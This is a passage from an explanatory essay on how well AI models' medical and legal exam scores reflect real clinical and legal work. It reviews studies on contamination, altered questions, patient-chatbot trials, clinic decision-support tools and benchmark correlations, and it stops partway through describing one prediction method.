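*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) applies this method to newer models, using puzzles that people had posted online. All nine models did worse on puzzles from after their cutoff than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. Opus 5.5's score fell by 6 points (from 66.7% to 60.7%), GPT-6.1 Sol's by 10 and Grok 4.7's by 24. With only 56 new puzzles, each difference has a standard error of about 8 points, and only the three largest drops were more than twice that. The new puzzles may also have been harder, especially for weaker models. For the strongest models, the results are consistent with contamination having a modest effect or none.

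### Changing the questions

Researchers can also reword a question without changing its meaning, or change only its numbers. A model that can solve the original problem should do about as well on the new version. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero, so the models had memorised the text and learned almost no mathematics from it.

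In a similar check in *MathConstruct* (2025), much more capable models scored about the same on reworded problems as on the originals. One of the 12 models scored 4 points lower, but with so many comparisons the difference could easily be chance. This check exposes verbatim memorisation well, but a model trained on paraphrases would probably pass it, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that such training also helps with unfamiliar questions from the same test.

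Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a bigger change to MedQA questions by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". In the lisinopril example, a candidate would have to see that amlodipine, chlorthalidone and furosemide don't explain the high potassium and then choose the new option. A clinician checked 100 altered questions, and 68 went into the test. Six models answered both versions, reasoning step by step.

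| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5–36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Three models share a row because the article's text and table disagree about which of them had which fall.

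Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models are more brittle than their scores suggest, and that people should supervise their clinical use. The falls are large, but the altered questions may simply be harder. A candidate can usually answer an ordinary question by finding the best option, but has to rule out every alternative to choose "none of the other answers". The study didn't test any doctors, so we don't know how much their scores would have fallen. Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models designed for extended reasoning, which suggests that the weakness may shrink as models improve.

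A model's general tendency to choose an option like "None of the answers is correct" also affects the result. Lasik and colleagues made similar changes to Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, and one small medical model, MediPhi, scored higher on the changed exams because it chose that option too readily.

The Polish study is much larger, with 21 models and more than 38,000 questions. The researchers could alter about two-thirds of the questions. Besides replacing correct answers, they removed options such as "answers C and D are correct", so that a model had to identify every correct answer. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 28 points lower on the altered English exams and 31 points lower on the Polish ones. Some of these changes make a question harder for anybody, and the study didn't include the leading commercial models.

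In a separate check for leaked questions, models had to pick out a question's original wording from slightly altered copies. The estimated contamination for Qwen3.5-35B was roughly 6% to 10%, depending on the year of the exam. If that model had memorised 10% of the questions, its original score of 74% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 71%. Leakage would then account for only about three of the 33 to 38 points the model lost when the questions were changed.

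Even 10% may be too high. The same check gave 13.5% to 18% for Llama 3.3 on questions from the 2026 exams, although Bedi and colleagues had tested that model in spring 2025, before those exams were held. The check evidently produces such figures even when a model has not seen the questions. Most of the fall in the Polish scores must therefore have come from the change of format and the extra difficulty.

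### Removing information

If a question depends on an X-ray, a model that doesn't receive the X-ray should have to guess. *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, is based on this idea. The figures here come from an earlier preprint, *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), by Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft.

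Researchers selected 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer properly without the accompanying image. Random guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67% and 37%. GPT-4o scored only 3% without the images because it often declined to answer. An agent that works alone should stop when essential information is missing, but GPT-4o got the lowest score on this test for doing so.

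The researchers then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%, the level of chance. Its earlier success must have depended on the original options, either because it had seen them before or because it could infer something from how they fitted together. With images, the same change raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%, since irrelevant options are easier to rule out. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about six points without images but raised it slightly with them. So the model did use the images when it had them, and shortcuts affected its score most when the images were missing.

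In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83% to 52%. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret, but a drop of that size suggests that the model often failed to revise its answer when the evidence changed.

The exact figures for GPT-5 are a poor guide to current models, but the problem they reveal hasn't disappeared. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 by the end of that year. The preprint reports that newer models did better under its tests, but it calls the gains modest. The newer models in García-Hidalgo's study evidently use the images, since they did clearly worse without them, but they could still answer many of the image questions when the images were removed.

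Hospitals may also prefer smaller open models that they can run on their own computers. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models on 171 image questions from Spain's exam for specialty training. Gemma-3-27B scored 67.8% with the right image, 69.6% with no image and 67.3% with an image from a different question. Its medical version showed the same pattern. A hospital that chose either model because it accepts images could not tell from the exam score whether the images help.

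The study also found that, across four models, between 13% and 38% of correct answers included a clinically unsound reason for rejecting a wrong option. The models' confidence was just as high in these answers as in the others. Another model graded the reasons and made some mistakes, so the true share may be lower.

### How much contamination explains

The best defence of exam scores is that models also do very well on exams written after their training, as the 94.8% score on the January 2026 Spanish exams showed. The four models in the study by Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues did at least as well on that year's exam for doctors as on older ones. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores of 95.6% to 97.2% for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 on Japanese medical exams. These scores are weaker evidence because they combine exam papers from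 2019 and 2025.

On new questions, c is close to zero, so the observed score is close to the true accuracy. The Spanish results therefore rule out memorisation as the main reason the strongest models pass medical exams. The best MedQA scores are only two or three points higher than 94.8%. This comparison is rough because the exams differ, but it suggests that contamination adds a few points at most.

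In the legal comparison by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.9% on bar questions but 55.5% on tasks for agents. For leakage alone to explain that gap, the model would need to have memorised about 91% of the bar questions. None of the evidence on professional exams points to leakage on that scale.

Contamination is a more serious problem for public coding tasks, and perhaps for weaker models, because they make more errors that leaked answers could mask. Training for a test's style and relying on shortcuts can also raise scores on a new exam, because the format stays the same from year to year. The first two premises therefore hold fairly well for the strongest models on medical exams, if "new questions of the same kind" means questions in the same format. Most of the gap must come from the differences between answering these questions and doing the job.

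## From complete questions to patients, records and clients

Whoever wrote the lisinopril question had already done much of a doctor's work. The writer chose the few facts that mattered and left out the rest. A real patient might talk mostly about a sore knee and never mention the salt substitute he bought last month, which is high in potassium. The writer also guaranteed that the facts were true. In a clinic, a potassium of 5.9 sometimes means only that blood cells burst in the sample tube, so a doctor may repeat the test before changing any drug. The writer also narrowed the possible treatments to four options, one of which had to be right.

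The candidate also knew from the question that there was a problem to solve. In a clinic, nobody points this out, and the hardest step may be noticing that a seemingly routine prescription renewal needs closer attention.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and the finished case in a benchmark. A model may miss a warning sign or give false reassurance before anyone has worked out what the medical question is, and a test that starts with a finished case can't detect these errors. If models do better on exams than on the job because exam writers have already prepared the case, they should do worse when researchers take that help away.

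### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct test, a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. For each, they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

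Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

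The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The last column of the table shows how often each model mentioned a relevant condition when a participant described the symptoms instead.

| Model | Full scenario: names a relevant condition | Full scenario: right level of care | Conversation: mentions a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
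| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users' odds. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. Chatbot users chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

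Communication broke down in both directions. Participants often didn't tell the model enough. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two other participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The researchers treat this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. A good doctor would have asked the first person how quickly the headache started.

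Participants also often left out relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly twice as often as participants included one in their final answers. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

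An agent that could book the appointment or call the ambulance itself would avoid this second problem, because the patient wouldn't have to choose among its suggestions. But it would still depend on what the patient told it, and it would have to choose the level of care. These three models chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, even when given every fact.

### Could a cheaper test have predicted this?

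Bean, Payne and colleagues checked whether scores on exam questions about the same conditions would have predicted the problem. For each of the three models and ten scenarios, they compared the model's accuracy on relevant MedQA questions, 236 in total, with the accuracy of the people who had used that model. The exam score was higher than the participants' score for level of care in 26 of the 30 comparisons, and for naming conditions in all 30. More importantly, the exam scores and the participants' scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

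The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. There were only six exam questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain, so a single answer could move a score by 10 percentage points or more, and that much noise can hide a real relationship. The comparison also covered only three models, so it is more informative about topics than about models. It suggests that a model's best exam topics weren't the ones where it helped people most, but it can't show whether a model with a higher overall exam score would make a better assistant.

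Developers can also test a chatbot by having a second model play the patient, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. The researchers tried this in 300 conversations with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, considerably better than the real participants. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

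When simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, real people scored only two or three points higher at choosing the level of care. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. A company that relied on simulated patients would therefore have overestimated its chatbot and misjudged which cases were dangerous.

### Limits of the experiment, and newer models

The participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients. Someone really in pain may describe it better, or may be too frightened to describe it well. The scoring also favours long lists. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that names five or six has more chances to match the doctors' list, so part of the fall from 94.9% to below 34.5% may come from the scoring. The scoring is much less likely to explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, since both groups answered the same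 question under the same rules.

The biggest limitation is the age of the models, which the researchers tested between August and October 2024. They say it is unclear whether improvements on medical benchmarks will carry over to real users. The evidence on newer models comes mostly from written scenarios, which can test the quality of the advice but not how well people would use it.

That evidence is mixed. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 versions of ChatGPT on sorting 45 cases into emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best version, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a more recent model, GPT-5.5, gave the best answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems.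 All three still underestimated the urgency of some cases and made major safety errors, especially in acute and high-risk situations.

The format of a test can itself cause failures of this kind. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports how five leading models handled 17 scenarios, each presented both as a structured case and as a message in a patient's own style. Accuracy rose from 63.6% on structured cases to 70.1% on patient-style messages. Making a test less like an exam can therefore raise a model's score, although these models still got about three in ten cases wrong.

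### Cases that unfold in stages

A doctor rarely has all the facts at the start. After hearing the symptoms, the doctor draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain them, and uses it to decide which tests to order. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on this process in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They revealed each of 29 published cases step by step and asked about the differential diagnosis, the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

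The models apparently did much worse at the beginning of a case than at the end. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a statement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

The second figure depends heavily on the scoring. Each question asked the model to select every correct option, and a response failed if it missed one or included a wrong one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), so it will fail about 80% of the time even though it judges most options correctly.

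The study's own summary score suggests that this is roughly what happened. To calculate it, the researchers plotted a model's accuracy in five areas on a radar chart and measured the area of the resulting shape, as a share of the largest possible area. For accuracies *r*₁ to *r*₅, in order around the chart, that share is

(*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₃*r*₄ + *r*₄*r*₅ + *r*₅*r*₁) / 5.

A model with an accuracy of 0.2 for differential diagnosis and a perfect 1 in the other four areas would score (3 + 0.4) / 5, or 0.68. Grok 4 scored 0.78, so its accuracy for differential diagnosis must have been well above 0.2, which is possible only if that measure gave credit for partly correct lists. Even with partial credit, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis in a statistical model covering all 21 systems.

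An incomplete list matters little if it leaves out a rare and harmless condition, but leaving out a heart attack could kill the patient. The scoring treated both as the same failure. The study also had no doctors for comparison, and the researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so current systems, which usually reason before they answer, might do better.

The models' task was easier than clinical work because they received the next set of findings after each stage, even if their differential diagnosis had been wrong. A doctor who doesn't think of a blood clot in the lung may never order the scan that would reveal it. An agent working alone would face the same problem, and its 90% accuracy on complete cases would be of little use if it didn't gather all the findings.

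*Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* measured how much the later findings helped several models diagnose 104 difficult cases, many of them rare or atypical. With only the symptoms and the physical examination, the best model named the right diagnosis in 42.2% of cases. With basic blood tests and scans added, the best result was 55.9%. The models are older and the cases were deliberately hard, so the rise is more informative than either figure.

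*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports a similar contrast within a single exam on prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got perfect scores on questions that involved matching related items. On questions that required combining a patient's history, stage of pregnancy and test results, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below a chief physician. Both kinds of questions covered the same subject, so a general lack of knowledge about prenatal medicine probably doesn't explain the gap. However, the comparison included only two physicians.

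### Real medical records

Exam questions use complete sentences and standard terms, while doctors' notes contain abbreviations, spelling mistakes and remarks that make sense only to colleagues. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from 59 sets of real clinical text in nine languages. The texts included patient records, case reports and online consultations, and the tasks included finding the symptoms in a note, predicting a diagnosis and assigning billing codes.

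The best BRIDGE score without worked examples was 44.8 out of 100, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reported that the same model had scored as high as 92 on medical exams and that it handled fewer than half of the tasks. In the original preprint, the exam score of 92 belongs to DeepSeek-R1, which got 44.2 on BRIDGE. This mistake changes little, because DeepSeek-R1's two scores are almost as far apart as the two in the article.

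The claim about "fewer than half" is more misleading, because 44.8 is an average of scores that measure very different things, not the share of tasks that the model completed. The best scores were 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another, 70.9 for sorting texts into categories, 18.4 for answering questions in free text and 9.9 for assigning standard medical codes. A model that understands a note well may still choose the wrong code from a catalogue of thousands. The benchmark also has no human baseline, so we don't know how a doctor would score.

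Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest in the study, after the researchers showed it five solved examples of each task. Five examples can't teach a model much medicine, but they can show which labels a data set uses and how much detail an answer needs, so part of the low score reflects unfamiliar conventions. A hospital could reasonably give a model the same help, since a new employee would also have to learn these conventions. Even with the examples, the best average was far below what the same kinds of models achieve on exams.

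The harder problem with records may be noticing what they don't contain. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how well models apply a hospital's policy to reports of incidents that harmed or could have harmed patients. Some reports lack necessary information, which a good assessor would notice and ask for. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B reached the right verdict in roughly 75% to 90% of cases, but scores for detecting missing information fell as low as 36.5% in this group of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the highest verdict accuracy but were also inconsistent in how they sought information. An exam can't reveal this weakness, because its questions are supposed to be complete.

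*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes this weakness to how language models are trained. Developers first train a model to continue text, which teaches it to build on the text it is given without teaching it to detect missing information. Later training rewards answers that people find helpful, and a confident answer may seem more helpful than another question. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the weakness is permanent. Software around the model can track missing facts and prompt the model to ask about them, and Google has tried this with real patients.

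### Questions from doctors

The best evidence in favour of exam scores is the NYU Langone and Texas comparison, in which general models beat specialised clinical tools both on MedQA and on real queries from physicians. The clinical tools were not far behind on MedQA, with OpenEvidence scoring 89.6% and UpToDate Expert AI 88.4%, according to TechTarget. On the real queries, the general models did better on average and on most individual questions. They also did better on HealthBench, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with the judgement of expert clinicians. Anyone who chose between the two kinds of product using MedQA scores would have chosen correctly.

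However, the exam scores poorly predicted the size of the differences on HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.6 percentage points higher than OpenEvidence on MedQA, or three questions out of 500, but led by 77 to 62.6 on HealthBench. The order of the general models also changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best MedQA score, but GPT-5.2 led on HealthBench with 88 to Gemini's 79.3.

The queries also came from physicians. A doctor typing a question has already examined the patient, decided what matters and put it into medical language, much as an exam writer does. The doctor will also judge the answer before using it. So the study is good evidence that exam scores can help a hospital choose a reference tool for its doctors. It doesn't contradict the Oxford experiment, where people without medical training had to do this work themselves.

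### Assistance in live clinics

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised internship see most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during a visit. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has advice, and red if the officer must read and acknowledge a warning before continuing. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate, the officer listened to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect.

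*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

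*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. Expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's notes. The odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds ratio for treatment plans was similar.

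The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes death and unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with AI. The two groups saw quite different numbers of patients at some clinics, which probably explains the reversal. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit.

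Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failures are rare in primary care. Expert ratings of real notes are much closer to the job than MedQA, but it remains unproven that better ratings mean healthier patients.

The trial also gives some idea of what would happen if such a tool acted on its own advice. Experts reviewed the model's responses in 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers were free to ignore those 42, but an unsupervised system would have acted on them. The alerts aren't a sample of ordinary visits, so 4.2% isn't an estimate of the error rate for the whole job.

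### An AI system that interviews patients

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) comes closer to independent work because it asks the questions itself. It uses general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models without special medical training. The software around the model keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, which the model uses to choose its next question. Before giving an assessment, AMIE summarises its understanding of the patient's case and invites the patient to correct any mistakes.

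Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 patients who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before seeing a clinician, while a doctor watched live. The doctors were told to stop the chat if they saw a risk of harm, serious distress caused by the AI or a request from the patient to end the session, but they never had to. Three times they added information for the patient, such as advice on when to seek emergency care or a correction after AMIE placed a past operation in the future.

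With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a clinic that saw 1,000 such patients a month would need to interrupt about 30 conversations, and nobody would be there to do it if the system worked alone.

Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. For the 98 patients who attended, AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75% and among up to seven possibilities in 90%. The full list may help a doctor, but an agent that must choose one treatment depends more on its first diagnosis being right. A treatment can still be right when the exact diagnosis is wrong. These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy, because no test had confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases. The clinicians had also received AMIE's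 list before they saw the patient, which may have influenced their conclusions.

Neither patients nor clinicians saw AMIE's treatment plans. Evaluators who didn't know the source of each plan found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's plans and the clinicians'. But they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective, qualities that licensing questions seldom test.

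The patients were also easier cases than a random group from the waiting room. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone who could only use a phone. The screening missed two people whose excluded problems came up only during the chat. The reason recorded for their visit wasn't what they really wanted to discuss, a mismatch that exam candidates never have to discover.

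The study is still encouraging about the main weakness in the Oxford experiment, because it shows that a system that asks good questions can get useful information from real patients. The developers did this without training a new medical model. The system has not yet been tested without a doctor watching. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial with the healthcare provider Included Health.

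### From the bar exam to court filings

Bar exam questions also state all the facts needed to answer them, while a real client may forget a contract or leave out an embarrassing email. Because multiple-choice answers require no citations, a model can score above 95% without showing that it can find a real court decision to support its argument.

In March 2023, lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case about an injury on a flight, filed a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented. A federal judge later fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The brief was filed about two weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4's bar exam score, so the lawyers must have used an earlier model, and the case isn't an example of a model that passed the exam and then failed in court.

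Such filings continued even as exam scores improved. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of court cases involving material that AI had made up. We can't calculate an error rate from the database because nobody knows how many documents people prepared with AI without trouble, and the entries involve models of very different quality.

Software can catch an invented case by looking up every citation. A real decision that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch, and searching court decisions won't turn up an email that the client forgot to mention.

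## How closely exam scores track other performance

Exams leave out much of a job, but their scores could still help predict which AI models will do the job well, just as exam scores modestly predict how well doctors perform. Researchers usually check this by comparing how the same models rank on an exam and on another task.

### Rank correlation

Suppose a clinic tests five models on a medical exam and on 100 old prescription renewal requests for which doctors have already agreed on the right decisions.

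| Model | Exam score | Exam rank | Renewals handled correctly | Renewal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 1 | 84% | 3 |
| B | 95% | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| C | 92% | 3 | 90% | 1 |
| D | 80% | 4 | 75% | 4 |
| E | 60% | 5 | 62% | 5 |

The rank correlation (ρ) depends only on the order of the models. For each model, take the difference *d* between its two ranks and square it. Models A and C each moved two places, so the squares add up to 4 + 4 = 8. For *n* models without ties,

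ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 0.6.

This exam puts seven of the ten possible pairs of models in the right order, and it is useful for ruling out D and E, the two weakest. But it ranks the three best models in reverse order, so a clinic that bought the top scorer would get the worst of the three.

### A general capability factor

The best argument for exam scores is that models that do well on one kind of test usually do well on others. The research group Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same area and 0.68 for benchmarks in different areas. A model's rank on a mathematics test is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank on coding tests as to its rank on other mathematics tests.

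Statisticians can summarise correlated benchmark scores with a factor, a single hidden number for each model that would account for many of its scores at once. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In a different collection of benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* put the share at about half. GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science exam, had the largest weight of any benchmark in that factor.

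Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model a capability *C*, each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and choose the values that best reproduce the known scores with the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, one three units above scores 95%, and one four units above scores 98%. The same gain in capability therefore adds fewer points as the score approaches 100%.

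Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, then tested whether the resulting capability scores predicted how well models work as agents, as measured by time horizons from the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Among models that the researchers had kept out of the fit, the combined capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, although METR's tasks are mostly about software. The median for single benchmarks was 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, did worse than guessing the average. These comparisons involved at most about 26 models, but they are evidence that exam scores help predict how well models work as agents.

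The reason a single factor explains so much is less clear. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. One deep ability may improve everything a model does, or developers may work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. The difference matters to a clinic whose renewal system involves work that no developer has trained for, because one deep ability would carry over to that work, while separately trained abilities might not.

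Epoch AI also found a smaller second pattern, which it calls "Claudiness" and sees as some evidence for separate training. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better at agent tasks than their general level would suggest, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern was only borderline significant. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found that scores on different benchmarks rise together, except that scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, were almost unrelated to scores on MMLU-Pro (a correlation of 0.04). Some of the paper's comparisons used as few as five models.

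Another explanation is model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, so an exam that separates large models from small ones will seem to predict performance on almost any task. It may be much less useful for choosing between two models of similar size.

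### MedQA and clinical evaluations

The most direct evidence about a profession comes from medicine. In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) collected 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 published studies, each of which tested at least three models in a clinical setting. For each task, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' results and their MedQA scores, and they gave more weight to tasks with larger samples. The overall correlation was 0.59, almost the same as in the five-model example. None of the other 14 benchmarks and subject tests they examined had a higher correlation with the task results.

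That figure overstates how well MedQA scores predict clinical performance, because many of the clinical evaluations were themselves exams. About 66% used multiple-choice questions, and 16% took their material from board exams, which doctors sit to qualify or to specialise. A high correlation in such cases shows mainly that scores on one exam predict scores on another. Written case descriptions, quizzes, board exams and frequently asked questions together supplied the material for 88% of the evaluations, so "clinical performance" here seldom means work with patients.

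Kim and Yoon found a correlation of 0.76 for tasks based on board exams, 0.66 for quizzes, 0.58 for frequently asked questions, 0.54 for case descriptions and 0.36 for other sources. The average, weighted by number of tasks, matches the overall 0.59. As a rough estimate, excluding the board exams lowers it to about 0.55, and excluding the quizzes as well lowers it to about 0.50.

The correlation with MedQA scores seems to depend less on an evaluation's format than on the kind of work it tests. It was 0.60 for multiple-choice evaluations and 0.55 for those that human experts rated. By kind of work, it was 0.70 for diagnosis, 0.48 for overall patient management and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical text. MedQA may therefore be least informative about how well an agent that renews prescriptions reads the patient's record, which it has to do before anything else.

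All these figures are imprecise. The average task compared 3.6 models, and with three models and no ties, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. About 42% of the scores on medical benchmarks were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from the models' other scores. When they hid some known scores to test this method, the estimates were off by about two points on average. Their search ended in January 2025, and more than half of the evaluations involved OpenAI's GPT models, so the results may not hold for current systems.

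The correlation between MedQA scores and clinical results may also have little to do with medicine. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, predicted clinical results almost as well as MedQA did, with a correlation of 0.54. Diagnosing pneumonia doesn't require school mathematics, but larger and newer models are better at both. MedQA scores also correlated slightly more strongly with scores on general benchmarks (0.87) than with scores on other medical benchmarks (0.81). A general capability factor would produce this pattern, which suggests that MedQA is useful largely because it shows how capable a model is overall.

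### Predicting agent scores from 100 questions

For agents, the strongest evidence in favour of short questions comes from Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*. Running one model through an agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars and take days, so they looked for a cheaper substitute. They tested 14 leading models on four agent benchmarks and on 19 sets of short questions, including GPQA and MMLU. Their method then works as follows for each agent benchmark:

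1. Set one of the 14 models aside.
2. For each of about 44,000 short questions, calculate how closely the other 13 models' results on that question follow their scores on the agent benchmark.
3. Choose 100 questions. Some have the strongest correlations of all, and others combine a strong correlation with a lot of information about how the models differ in general.
4. Fit a formula that turns a model's results on those questions into a predicted agent score. Resample the agent tasks at random many times while fitting, so that the formula depends less on chance results.
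5. Predict the score of the model set aside, and compare it with the real one.
6. Repeat this for each of the 14 models.

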